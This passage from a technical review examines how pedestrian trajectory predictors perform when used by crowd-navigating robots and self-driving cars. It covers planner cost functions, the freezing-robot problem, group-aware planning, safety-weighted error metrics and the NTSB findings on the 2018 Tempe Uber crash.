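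Makansi and colleagues also describe a reverse test, which adds a person from another time or another recording to the scene. This person can't have affected what happened, so their contribution should be close to zero. A large value would mean the model reacts to nearby people without distinguishing those who matter.

The main limitation is that the score measures how much neighbours improve accuracy, averaged over whole datasets, so rare encounters with couples hardly affect it. If a model predicted a socially acceptable detour around a couple but on the wrong side, the couple's contribution would be negative. However, Shapley values can be calculated for single scenes, so the test could be limited to encounters in which someone is heading for the gap between two partners.

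## Testing the predictor inside a moving robot

Closed-loop tests, in which a robot acts on the predictions and people react to it, have given mixed results. Learned predictors have sometimes helped a robot arrive sooner or keep farther from people, but a robot that planned with Social GAN did not perform measurably better than one that assumed everyone would keep walking straight.

### How a planner uses predictions

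Most of the robots in these tests use model predictive control (MPC), a planner that repeatedly simulates several candidate motions a few seconds ahead, carries out the start of the best one, and plans again. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, describe a simple version. Ten times a second, the planner considers moving at constant speed in each of ten directions, 36 degrees apart. It simulates each candidate for ten steps of 0.1 seconds and gives it a cost. In slightly simplified form, the cost is

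$$J=a_g\,J_{\text{goal}}(s)+\mathbb{E}\Big[a_p\,J_{\text{people}}(s,\hat s^{1:n})+a_c\,\lVert s-\hat s\rVert\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the robot's simulated path and $\hat s^{1:n}$ are the predicted paths of the $n$ people. The first term is high when the robot makes little progress towards its goal, and the second is high when it comes close to somebody. The weights $a$ determine how much each term counts.

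The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the predictor's samples, so every sample affects the choice. If five of 20 samples put somebody in the robot's way, the candidate gets roughly a quarter of the penalty it would get if all 20 did.

The last term accounts for the robot's own influence. Poddar and colleagues gave Social GAN the robot's track as if it were another pedestrian's, so the model also predicts a path $\hat s$ for the robot. Its predictions for the people depend on the robot roughly following that path, so the term penalises candidates that depart from it.

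Suppose the robot is heading toward a couple. If it moves aside early, they may stay on course, but if it keeps coming straight at them, they may step apart. A single prediction made before the robot chooses its path can't be right in both cases.

### The freezing robot

Three friends are walking abreast towards a robot in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide, with 0.3 metres between neighbours and 0.15 metres at each wall. The predictor predicts that they will keep walking abreast. The robot is also half a metre wide, so every path forward leads to a predicted collision, and the planner stops the robot. The friends would probably close up or fall into line once they noticed it.

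Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, defines it as a robot stopping or making unnecessary manoeuvres because its surroundings have become so complex that the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. A more accurate predictor of the same kind wouldn't help in the corridor, because this one already predicted correctly what the friends would do if the robot weren't there.

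One remedy is to predict the people and the robot together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, start with a separate probability distribution for each path $f$, given the observed positions $z$, and multiply them by an interaction factor $\psi$:

$$p(f^R,f^1,\dots,f^n\mid z)\;\propto\;\psi(f^R,f^1,\dots,f^n)\;p(f^R\mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(f^i\mid z)$$

The factor is small when any two paths come close at the same moment, whether they belong to two people or to a person and the robot ($R$). The planner finds the most probable combination of paths and follows the robot's path from it. In the corridor, that combination could have the friends move over a little and the robot keep to the wall.

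Trautman and colleagues tested robot navigation planners among lunchtime customers in a university cafeteria, and completed 488 of about 800 attempted runs. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. The cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operator at densities near one person per square metre. A purely reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

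The robot's appearance mattered too. Customers hardly noticed the original machine in a crowd, so the team built it up to about the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. None of the predictors discussed so far has an input for how noticeable a robot is.

Relying on pedestrians to cooperate can conflict with group avoidance. If a couple part to let a robot through, they have cooperated and the robot has reached its goal without a collision, but it has split the group. A planner that predicts that people will make room may therefore learn or choose paths that split groups, unless its cost function discourages them.

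A planner can also assume cooperation without a sophisticated predictor. The planner in *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) uses constant-velocity prediction. Discarding every candidate with a predicted collision can make the robot freeze, so the planner lowers the value of those candidates instead. It lowers the value less when the collision is further off, because both parties have time to adjust. If the uncertainty about each party's position has tripled by the time of the predicted collision, the planner divides the estimated collision risk by a further nine.

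In simulated crowds of up to one person per square metre, adding this planner to a standard short-range one cut the average trip from 15.5 to 14.5 seconds and slightly reduced collisions. The simulated people moved in groups of up to four, but Probst and colleagues measured distance and collisions, so it is unclear how often the robot passed through a group.

### Social GAN on a robot

Poddar and colleagues ran their planner on a self-balancing robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres, under three conditions:

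- **Cooperative:** three people and the robot walked or drove between the corners.
- **Aggressive:** one person swapped corners with the robot and made no effort to avoid it.
- **Distracted:** one person set off across the space and quickly turned back.

Three versions of the planner used different predictions: constant velocity, one Social GAN sample, or 20 Social GAN samples. Each version had 20 trials in the cooperative condition and ten in each other condition.

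| Predictor | Cooperative, ADE / FDE (m) | Aggressive, ADE / FDE (m) | Distracted, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN, best of 20 | 0.257 / 0.388 | 0.276 / 0.423 | 0.345 / 0.531 |
| Social GAN, one sample | 0.357 / 0.575 | 0.393 / 0.637 | 0.504 / 0.827 |
| Constant velocity | 0.389 / 0.644 | 0.334 / 0.539 | 0.462 / 0.753 |

The top row scores the best of Social GAN's 20 samples, whereas the planner had to average over all of them. Poddar and colleagues conclude from that row that Social GAN's accuracy carries over from recordings to a robot. With one sample, however, Social GAN was more accurate than constant velocity only among cooperative walkers. Its ADE was 6 centimetres higher than constant velocity's with the aggressive walker and 4 centimetres higher with the distracted one.

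They judged navigation by the time to the goal and the smallest gap between the robot and a person. With 20 samples, the robot tended to reach its goal quickly among cooperative walkers and usually stayed more than half a metre from them. However, no difference between the planners was statistically significant in any condition. Trials with lower prediction errors tended to be safer and faster, but with a lot of scatter. This tendency is also hard to interpret, because a robot that gets in a person's way can make them swerve, which raises the prediction error.

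The experiment could only have detected large effects, so it could easily have missed a modest but useful gain in safety. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between planners, the difference has to be about 0.9 standard deviations between trials with 20 trials per planner, or about 1.3 with ten.

The small space probably also made gains harder. In the cooperative condition, four bodies had to pass through the middle of a space 3.6 metres wide. Poddar and colleagues note that even the best-of-20 error was often close to a metre, which is large when there is so little room for another route. The candidate motions also covered only one second, and people seldom stray far from a straight line in that time.

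The study is good evidence that replacing constant-velocity prediction with an off-the-shelf Social GAN doesn't greatly change a robot's navigation. It is much weaker evidence that better predictions wouldn't help, because Social GAN's predictions were not clearly better than the constant-velocity ones.

Participants said informally that the robot using Social GAN was predictable, safer and more comfortable to be around, which hints at a benefit that the measures missed. Poddar and colleagues didn't collect ratings, so these comments are little more than a reason to measure people's impressions next time.

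### Robots that did better with learned predictors

Tests on a delivery robot built by Continental gave more favourable results. Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, compared constant velocity with Social-Implicit, the small network that Mohamed and colleagues proposed alongside their distribution measures. They ran ten scenes once with each predictor. Each scene had one to three pedestrians walking set routes, so each figure below averages three or four runs.

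| Pedestrians | Predictor | ADE (m) | Closest distance (m) | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Social-Implicit | 0.46 | 0.50 | 14.8 |
| 1 | Constant velocity | 1.66 | 0.31 | 18.8 |
| 2 | Social-Implicit | 0.56 | 0.30 | 24.8 |
| 2 | Constant velocity | 0.75 | 0.22 | 19.8 |
| 3 | Social-Implicit | 0.56 | 0.26 | 21.2 |
| 3 | Constant velocity | 0.94 | 0.19 | 18.7 |

With Social-Implicit, the robot kept farther from people in all three settings and moved more smoothly with one pedestrian and with three. It was faster with one pedestrian but slower with two or three, although Aslam and colleagues conclude that it had a 21–47% advantage in reaching the goal. They describe the benefits as applying to crowded scenes, but they tested the robot with at most three pedestrians. They report no significance tests, and with three or four runs per figure, one awkward encounter could change the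 result.

Accuracy improved most in the runs with only one pedestrian, who had nobody except the robot to interact with. The constant-velocity model's error in those runs was 1.66 metres, nearly three times its error on the ETH recording. One possible explanation is that the robot's sensors gave noisy estimates of walking speed and the network smoothed them. That would be useful on a robot, but it has nothing to do with social behaviour.

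In Aslam and colleagues' robot tests, the network's predictions were too narrow. The samples had a variance of only 0.018 square metres, compared with 0.127 on recorded data, while the average Mahalanobis distance rose from 3.0 to 5.1, so people were on average about five standard deviations from the centre of the prediction. A planner that used this spread as its measure of uncertainty would have greatly underestimated how far people could be from their predicted positions. These results conflict with the paper's explanation that the robot kept wider margins because the network made broader, more cautious predictions.

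*SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compares four predictors within one planner. It uses a diffusion model that predicts the paths of everyone in the scene together. The planner then adjusts those predictions for each possible robot motion, using ORCA, a hand-written collision-avoidance algorithm, to calculate how people would make room. If the model predicts that someone will go either left or right, and the robot plans to go right, the planner gives more weight to the samples in which the person goes left.

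The first test simulated 500 encounters with three people in a corridor 1.75 metres wide. The last row of the table gives results for a simpler planner that treats the predictions as fixed.

| Predictor | Reached goal | Time (s) | Full stops per second | Collisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, everyone together | 100% | 6.82 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Diffusion, each person separately | 98% | 7.54 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
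| AgentFormer | 97% | 7.67 | 0.43 | 0.007 |
| Constant velocity to infer a goal | 95% | 8.86 | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| Constant velocity, fixed predictions | 97% | 6.53 | 0.55 | 0.018 |

Joint prediction reduced freezing, and adjusting the predictions to the robot's plan avoided most of the collisions that occurred with fixed predictions. But the simulated people also followed ORCA, so the planner had an unusually good model of how they would react. The learned predictors had been fine-tuned on data from the same simulator.

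Samavi and colleagues then ran a real robot 240 times among one to three people in a 5-by-9-metre space. With one person, the choice of predictor made little difference. With two or three, the robot took the shortest and most direct trips when it used joint prediction. Yet the joint model didn't consistently have the lowest ADE, so ranking the predictors by prediction error would not have identified the best one for this robot.

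The robot spent the least time within 0.45 metres of anyone when it used the constant-velocity predictor. However, people made larger detours around this robot than around the others, apparently because it sometimes turned towards them and they moved away. The result may therefore not mean that this robot was the safest, since a large distance can come from people avoiding the robot as well as from the robot's own care in giving them space.

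Fine-tuning may explain why this result differs from Poddar and colleagues' null result. Samavi and colleagues adapted their networks to data collected with the robot, whereas Poddar and colleagues used a Social GAN trained on the ETH recordings, in which nobody meets a robot. The planners also differed, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered.

Samavi and colleagues also ran the robot outdoors for 8.86 kilometres using only its own sensors. It encountered up to eight pedestrians at a time and drove itself 99% of the time. They tested only one predictor outdoors, so these runs show that the system works outside the laboratory but not that joint prediction is the reason.

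### Allowing for prediction errors

A planner can also become safer by measuring its recent prediction errors and widening its safety margins accordingly. *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method in 300 pairs of simulated runs with a moving obstacle. The method cut the number of runs with physical contact from 30 (10.0%) to four (1.33%), and trips took 0.68 seconds longer on average.

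*CoCoNav* (2026) presents a related method, tested in simulation and on a four-legged robot. The method adjusts a separate error bound for each prediction step so that, over the long run, a chosen share of people's true positions falls within the bounds.

These methods make a planner less dependent on a low ADE, but a wider margin around each person also leaves the robot fewer gaps to pass through. In the corridor with the three friends, the wider margin would make the robot more likely to freeze unless the planner also accounted for the friends making room.

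### Planning around groups

A planner whose only social penalty is for closeness to the nearest person treats a group the same as separate individuals. If two partners are standing two metres apart, the midpoint is one metre from each, so it gets the same penalty as a point one metre outside the pair. A path through the midpoint will often have a lower total penalty because it is more direct.

In *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments*, Wang and colleagues replace individual people with the shapes of the groups found by clustering. With $D$ as the distance from the robot to the nearest group's edge, counted as negative inside the group, the cost of being near people is

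$$J_{\text{people}}=e^{-D}$$

This value is 0.61 half a metre outside a group and 1.65 half a metre inside, and it keeps rising towards the middle. A small network predicts how each shape will move and change.

In the tests, the planner steered the robot through scenes from ETH/UCY, either along with the main flow of pedestrians or across it. In one set of trials, the pedestrians followed their recorded paths and ignored the robot. In the other, ORCA moved them between the same starting points and destinations, and they avoided the robot. "Comfort" is the share of trials in which the robot never enters a group's space, with collisions counted as entries. The averages below give equal weight to the ten combinations of scene and direction.

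| What the planner avoids | No intrusion, recorded crowd | Path, recorded crowd (m) | No intrusion, simulated crowd | Path, simulated crowd (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, at their present positions | 63% | 17.4 | 68% | 14.0 |
| People, constant velocity | 85% | 17.5 | 74% | 13.8 |
| People, Social GAN | 83% | 17.5 | 74% | 13.8 |
| Groups, at their present positions | 87% | 20.9 | 82% | 15.4 |
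| Groups, predicted shapes | 89% | 20.6 | 87% | 15.1 |

Social GAN did no better than constant velocity at keeping the robot out of groups, although it was trained to produce socially acceptable paths. Planning around group shapes made a bigger difference, especially in the simulated crowds, where it cut the share of trials with an intrusion from 26% to 13%. In one example where both robots reached their goals, the Social GAN planner cut through a simulated group and forced a member to stop, while the group planner went behind the group.

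The comparison somewhat favours the group planner, because its cost function is based on the same group space that the comfort measure uses. That space is much wider than the convex hull of the members. In most of the scenes, the paper's formulas extend it about 1.1 metres to each side of someone walking at 1.3 metres per second, so a robot passing a couple one metre to the side counts as intruding. The measure also seems to cover the space around people walking alone, since every pedestrian gets a group label. The figures are good evidence that the planner gives people more room, but they don't show how often any of the robots went between two companions.

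Leaving extra room made the robot fail more often when it crossed a recorded crowd. The group planner reached its goal in about 90% of those trials, compared with 98% for constant velocity, mostly because it ran out of time. In the simulated crowds, where people made way for the robot, the group planner succeeded in 98% of trials.

### A simpler group shape, and six opinions

The original group planner was too slow for a real robot. *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation* (Wang and Steinfeld, 2026) reports that it took 0.84 seconds per planning step with recorded crowds, on a machine with a powerful graphics card, when the robot needed a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Wang and Steinfeld replaced the full group shape with a pentagon based on the side of the group that faces the robot. Social GAN predicts how three points on that side will move. It was trained to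 predict the movement of people rather than the corners of a shape, but the planner doesn't seem to need very accurate predictions.

| What the planner avoids | Predictor | Closest distance (m) | Path (m) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | constant velocity | 1.40 | 18.1 | 99.8% |
| People | Social GAN | 1.33 | 17.8 | 96.3% |
| Group shapes | none | 1.56 | 22.7 | 99.4% |
| Group shapes | constant velocity | 1.68 | 22.5 | 99.8% |
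| Group shapes | Social GAN | 1.66 | 22.9 | 99.3% |
| Group shapes | image-based network | 1.62 | 22.7 | 99.8% |
| Visible edge | Social GAN | 1.58 | 22.3 | 97.1% |

These figures are for recorded crowds. Avoiding whole groups kept the robot about 0.3 metres farther from people but added 4 to 5 metres to its path. Prediction increased that distance from people by roughly 0.1 metres compared with using the groups' present shapes. The choice of predictor hardly mattered, and moving each shape forward at constant velocity worked as well as any other method. Wang and Steinfeld measured the distance to the nearest person but not intrusions into groups, so we can't tell from the added distance whether the robot went around groups or just stayed farther from everybody.

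They also tested the visible-edge planner on a real robot with six college participants walking in three pairs. For comparison, the same people encountered a robot whose controller was trained with reinforcement learning, by trial and error in simulation, and had no explicit representation of groups. After three runs with each robot in each scenario, they rated from 1 to 7 how natural and comfortable the encounter felt.

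When the robot crossed their path, participants preferred the group-aware version, which tended to go behind people, while the other often cut in front. When the robot travelled with the flow, they rated the group-aware version lower on both questions, even though it kept farther away. It made a wide detour around all three pairs, and participants said its movements were hard to predict. The other version followed the pair ahead and passed between the two pairs coming towards it.

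Six people are too few to establish a preference. The two robots also differed in sensing and planning, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of representing groups. But the result in the flow scenario is a reason not to treat distance as a measure of comfort. A robot can give a couple plenty of room and still make them uneasy if they can't tell where it is going.

### What each kind of test can show

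People in recorded crowds walk as real people do, including in groups, but they don't react to the robot. Someone may walk straight into it, and a gap that would have opened for a real robot stays closed. Recorded crowds therefore favour planners that keep well away from people over those that rely on cooperation. They can show that a robot planned a path through a couple, but not whether the couple would have stopped, parted or refused to give way.

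Simulated pedestrians react to the robot, but they often give way too readily. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier study of an ORCA crowd in which an agent that did not try to avoid collisions was safer than agents that did, because everyone else got out of its way. ORCA also has no rule for keeping companions together, so two of them may separate as readily as strangers. Its pedestrians often walk in perfectly straight segments, which suits constant-velocity prediction. In Poddar and colleagues' own simulation, Social GAN predicted these pedestrians less accurately than constant velocity did, although the robot's navigation again showed no clear difference.

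Laboratory trials provide real reactions, but from a few people who know they are in an experiment and have been told where to walk. The aggressive walker, for instance, was following instructions. Few laboratories have space for a dense crowd, and people may behave differently once a robot is no longer a novelty. The cafeteria trials avoided many of these problems by using ordinary customers, but an operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected the customers' behaviour.

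Even a large simulation can produce a ranking of robot strategies that holds only for one kind of pedestrian. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 7,488 robot runs, comparing a robot that reacts late, one that pulls aside early and waits, and one that uses ORCA to share the avoidance. To create different populations, they had a language model answer questions as 600 fictional people, then used fixed formulas to turn the answers into settings such as walking speed, preferred clearance and willingness to yield.

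One test used 202 of the fictional people and changed only how much of a hurry they were in. This reversed 8.6% of the pairwise comparisons between robots when the robots were ranked by travel time, and 22.4% when they were ranked by how much they delayed pedestrians. Being in a hurry reduced pedestrians' delays with the late-reacting robot and the ORCA robot, but increased them with the robot that pulled aside.

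Delay is a useful addition to the distance measures because it compares each pedestrian's trip with the same trip when no robot is present. It would capture the detours that people made around Samavi and colleagues' constant-velocity robot. The worst-affected tenth of pedestrians lost about four times as much time as the average, so a low mean delay can also hide much longer delays for a few people.

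The reversal rates depend on how Tan and colleagues modelled the pedestrians. In a smaller set of scenes, the rate for average delay was 10.5% with ORCA pedestrians and 35.2% with another walking model, while the rate for robot travel time stayed at 2–3%. The pedestrians are simulated, and none of the three robots uses a learned predictor. The simulation also leaves out group behaviour, so it can't measure how much a robot disturbs a couple by making them step apart.

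## Judging a predictor for cars and delivery robots on public streets

A small robot in a corridor can usually stop within a step or two of detecting a mistake. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres a second, so its planner has to decide whether to brake long before a pedestrian reaches the lane. Traffic, kerbs and crossings also affect where people walk.

The usual recordings show little close interaction between pedestrians and vehicles. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* that ETH/UCY lacks realistic traffic and that the large driving datasets come mostly from structured roads, where the two seldom interact closely. Their own dataset uses footage from public surveillance cameras at four sites and includes night and snow. But its positions are off by an average of 0.28 metres, more than the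 best-of-20 ADE of the leading models on ETH/UCY, so it can't be used to rank models whose errors differ by only a few centimetres.

### Stopping distance

A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ that takes a time $t_r$ to react and then brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table is based on an assumed reaction time of half a second and assumed braking rates of 7 m/s² for cars and 2 m/s² for a delivery robot.

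| Vehicle and speed | Reacting (m) | Braking (m) | Total (m) | Time to stop (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, 6 km/h | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Car, 30 km/h | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Car, 50 km/h | 7 | 14 | 21 | 2.5 |
| Car, 72 km/h (45 mph) | 10 | 29 | 39 | 3.4 |

The shortest useful prediction horizon is roughly the time the vehicle takes to stop. The usual 4.8-second horizon is long enough for all four cases, and the main driving datasets use six or eight seconds.

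Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 28 metres from someone standing at the kerb. The car's path is 2 metres wide, and its near edge is 1 metre in front of the person, who now walks straight across at 1.2 metres per second. The person is in the path from 0.8 to 2.5 seconds, and the car would arrive after 2.0 seconds.

Suppose a person steps off the kerb and walks straight across the road at 1.2 metres per second. A "kerb" prediction has the person staying put. A "diagonal" prediction has the person crossing at the right pace but also drifting along the road, away from the car, at 1.2 metres per second. Both errors grow by 0.48 metres per step and reach 5.76 metres at the twelfth and last step, so the two predictions have the same ADE (3.12 metres) and the same FDE (5.76 metres). But only the diagonal prediction puts the person in the car's path.

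With the diagonal prediction, the car brakes at once and stops 7 metres short of where the person is crossing. With the kerb prediction, it carries on. If it starts to react only when the person enters the strip, it has 16 metres left and hits the person at about 28 km/h. If the next observation, 0.4 seconds later, corrects the prediction, the car stops with less than 2 metres to spare.

### Errors of unequal cost

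The opposite mistake, predicting a crossing when the person stays at the kerb, costs a needless stop. That isn't free, since passengers get thrown forward and a driver behind may not react in time, but it is much cheaper than hitting somebody. If $p$ is the probability that the person steps out, $C_h$ the cost of a collision and $C_b$ the cost of braking for nothing, braking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b+C_h}$$

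If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever $p$ is above about 1%. (A real planner can also slow down a little and wait for more information.)

If someone at the kerb has a 20% chance of stepping out, the most likely path is to stay there, and a planner that received only that path would not slow down. This is a reason to doubt an argument in *Snapshot* by Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024), who built a benchmark of more than a million pedestrian samples from the Argoverse 2 driving dataset. They argue that in the short term only the most likely path matters to a vehicle, because a person either crosses in front of it or doesn't. Their argument is stronger as a criticism of best-of-N scoring, which ignores probabilities altogether.

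Different prediction errors matter for a delivery robot. At walking pace, it can stop within 1.5 metres and is unlikely to injure anyone badly, but it can block a wheelchair user or trip someone by stopping suddenly. Because it shares the pavement with groups, group avoidance matters both for its own route and for forecasting the paths of people who step aside for others.

For a car, group cohesion probably matters more. If a parent steps off the kerb, a child beside them will often follow, and a predictor that treats the two separately may forecast that the child will stay behind.

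### Counting large errors

Counting large errors instead of averaging them with smaller ones can make a score more relevant to safety. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) does this with drone recordings of a junction in Aachen that has a 50 km/h limit and no traffic lights. Its models take 1.6 seconds of movement as input and predict the next 2.4 seconds.

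They changed the training loss and the model's inputs. The loss multiplies the squared error by 1.2 whenever a predicted coordinate is off by more than 1 metre. The model also receives whether each pedestrian is in one of four crossing areas and their time to collision with up to nine vehicles, which is the time until the pedestrian and vehicle would collide if neither changed speed or direction. The table gives results for 59,095 test samples.

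| Model | ADE / FDE (m) | Samples with ADE over 1 m | Samples with FDE over 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only, ordinary loss | 0.210 / 0.550 | 247 | 7,521 |
| Positions only, weighted loss | 0.190 / 0.503 | 161 | 6,033 |
| Extra inputs, ordinary loss | 0.205 / 0.545 | 213 | 7,271 |
| Extra inputs, weighted loss | 0.184 / 0.491 | 107 | 5,655 |

The best model has an ADE of 18 centimetres, but it still misplaces the pedestrian by more than a metre at the end of 9.6% of its forecasts. Most of the improvement in FDE comes from the loss, and the extra inputs about traffic add little. When Avineri and colleagues fed those inputs directly into the ordinary network, ADE rose to 1.56 metres.

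The drop from 161 to 107 large errors is weaker evidence than it looks because the samples overlap, with a new one starting every 0.2 seconds. They come from at most about 420 people, or about 140 samples per person, so a single pedestrian's track could account for the whole difference. The study also has no constant-velocity baseline, which would have been useful because its simplest network missed by 26 metres on average.

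Counting errors over a metre also ignores their direction, so it would count the kerb prediction and the diagonal prediction as equally bad. Time to collision could distinguish them, but here it is an input to the model and not part of the score. Avineri and colleagues say their results are not evidence of a lower crash risk. Their prediction horizon is also slightly shorter than the 2.5 seconds the table above gives for a car to stop from 50 km/h.

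### Weighting errors by their effect on the vehicle

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, proposed a score that does depend on consequences. They learn a cost function $c$ from recorded human driving, which is high when the vehicle comes close to others or leaves its lane. They then calculate how strongly the cost would change if the predicted position $\hat s_a$ of road user $a$ moved slightly, and use that sensitivity to weight each error:

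$$g_a=\lVert\nabla_{\hat s_a}c\rVert\qquad\qquad \text{planning-informed ADE}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A} f(g_a)\,\mathrm{ADE}_a$$

Here $A$ is the set of road users and $f$ turns the sensitivity into a weight. In a simulated head-on encounter, they compared two predictions with identical ADE and FDE. The prediction that veered into the vehicle's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, and the one that steered away had 0.21. The true path had 0.57. They set the weight to

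$$f=1+\max(0,\;g_{\text{predicted}}-g_{\text{true}})$$

which gives 1.33 for the prediction that veers into the path and 1 for the other. (They describe the gap as 25%, which is correct only if one measures down from the larger score.)

This weighting penalises false alarms but not missed crossings. In the example of the person at the kerb, the true path runs in front of the car and should have a high sensitivity, while the predicted path stays at the kerb and should have a low one. The predicted sensitivity minus the true one is therefore negative, and the weight stays at 1. The dangerous kerb prediction would score no worse than the diagonal one and perhaps better. Using the absolute difference $|g_{\text{predicted}}-g_{\text{true}}|$ would correct this, and a developer could add a larger factor for misses.

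The sensitivities look useful. On real driving data, they were high for a group crossing the street, a jaywalker and people about to use a crossing. They were usually low for the nearest pedestrians, who were just walking along the pavement. Ivanovic and Pavone also found that Trajectron++ predicted pedestrians with a strong or weak influence on the vehicle's plan about equally well, and did worst on those with a moderate influence.

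### Do lower errors mean better driving?

The most direct test is to put several predictors into the same vehicle and compare how well it drives with each. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, using a simulator with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They ran eight predictors with two planners, in 50 scenarios each, and combined near-collisions, average speed and smoothness into one driving score.

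ADE on recorded data had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, the car tended to drive better when the predictor had higher errors. The correlation was much stronger when Tran and colleagues measured ADE while the simulated car was driving on each predictor's output, so that other road users could react to it. They attribute 70–77% of the mismatch to the "dynamics gap", the difference between a recording and a world that responds to the vehicle. Those percentages are rough because the study covered only eight predictors.

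Computing time also affected the results. When the simulation ran at full speed, constant velocity had the highest driving score (0.753), followed by a plain LSTM (0.644) and a transformer called HiVT (0.616). When the simulation was slowed thirtyfold, giving the planner time to use the slower models, constant velocity scored 0.761, the LSTM 0.766 and HiVT 0.753, so almost all of constant velocity's lead at full speed came from its shorter computing time.

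In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) report results for three learned predictors across 9,059 driving scenarios. For each predictor, better accuracy went with a lower driving score, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.42. These correlations compare scenarios, not predictors, and slow traffic is easy to predict but lowers the driving score, which rewards efficiency. The result therefore doesn't show that better accuracy makes driving worse. The correlation between accuracy and collisions was close to zero (0.12 at most).

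Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide spread of predictions in critical ones. The score correlates weakly with driving performance, at 0.18 to 0.27 across the three predictors. Rewarding spread also has a drawback, because a predictor can scatter its samples over a large area and still miss the place where somebody steps out.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compares displacement errors with human judgements of whether a vehicle's planned path adds a threat. Larger errors went with more threats among the plans of a single planner, but the relation was weaker across planners. The paper measures errors in the vehicle's own path, but the same pattern is plausible for pedestrian forecasts. ADE may therefore help a team decide whether its latest version is an improvement, but be a poor way to choose between different models.

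### Predictors on a real car's sensor data

*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, 2024) tested four learned models on data from an automated car in central Tartu, Estonia. The researchers replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of raw sensor data through the car's software, so the predictors received tracks with the usual detection errors. They scored a new forecast each time a new position arrived. Every model had to finish within 0.4 seconds on a laptop.

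| Predictor | One prediction, ADE / FDE (m) | Best of 5, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 / 2.97 | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 / 3.28 | 1.64 / 3.02 |
| SGNet | 1.85 / 3.48 | 1.39 / 2.65 |
| GATraj | 1.87 / 3.59 | 1.13 / 2.01 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 / 5.21 | 1.91 / 3.74 |

When each model made only one prediction, none of the learned models beat constant velocity. All the errors were several times larger than on ETH/UCY. Zabolotnii and colleagues used networks trained on ETH/UCY or the Stanford Drone Dataset and didn't retrain them, because the tracks from the car were too noisy. The result is therefore a fair warning about using a published model without retraining it, but it doesn't show what a model trained on street data could do. It is also weak evidence about social behaviour, since only PECNet used information about other people. GATraj can use this information too, but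 the laptop was too slow to run that version.

Two smaller findings matter for anyone preparing a release. First, people often came into view too late to provide 3.2 seconds of history. With only two observed positions instead of eight, PECNet's best-of-5 ADE rose from 1.64 to 2.04 metres and SGNet's from 1.39 to 2.19, while GATraj's rose only from 1.13 to 1.28. Second, when the team ran the same scene 20 times, timing differences in the software made ADE vary with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 centimetres, which is more than the gap between most leading models on ETH/UCY.

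### How path prediction failed in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the system classified her and where it predicted she would go.

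| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
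| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system detected her early enough but never predicted that she would walk across. It built each forecast from an object's past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she was moving steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

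Even if the system had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have used her measured velocity to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 45 mph. Uber had limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, stopping would have taken about 42 metres, plus 10 metres for a half-second reaction. A correct forecast at that moment would have let the car stop with more than 20 metres to spare. By 1.5 seconds before impact, only about 28 metres remained.

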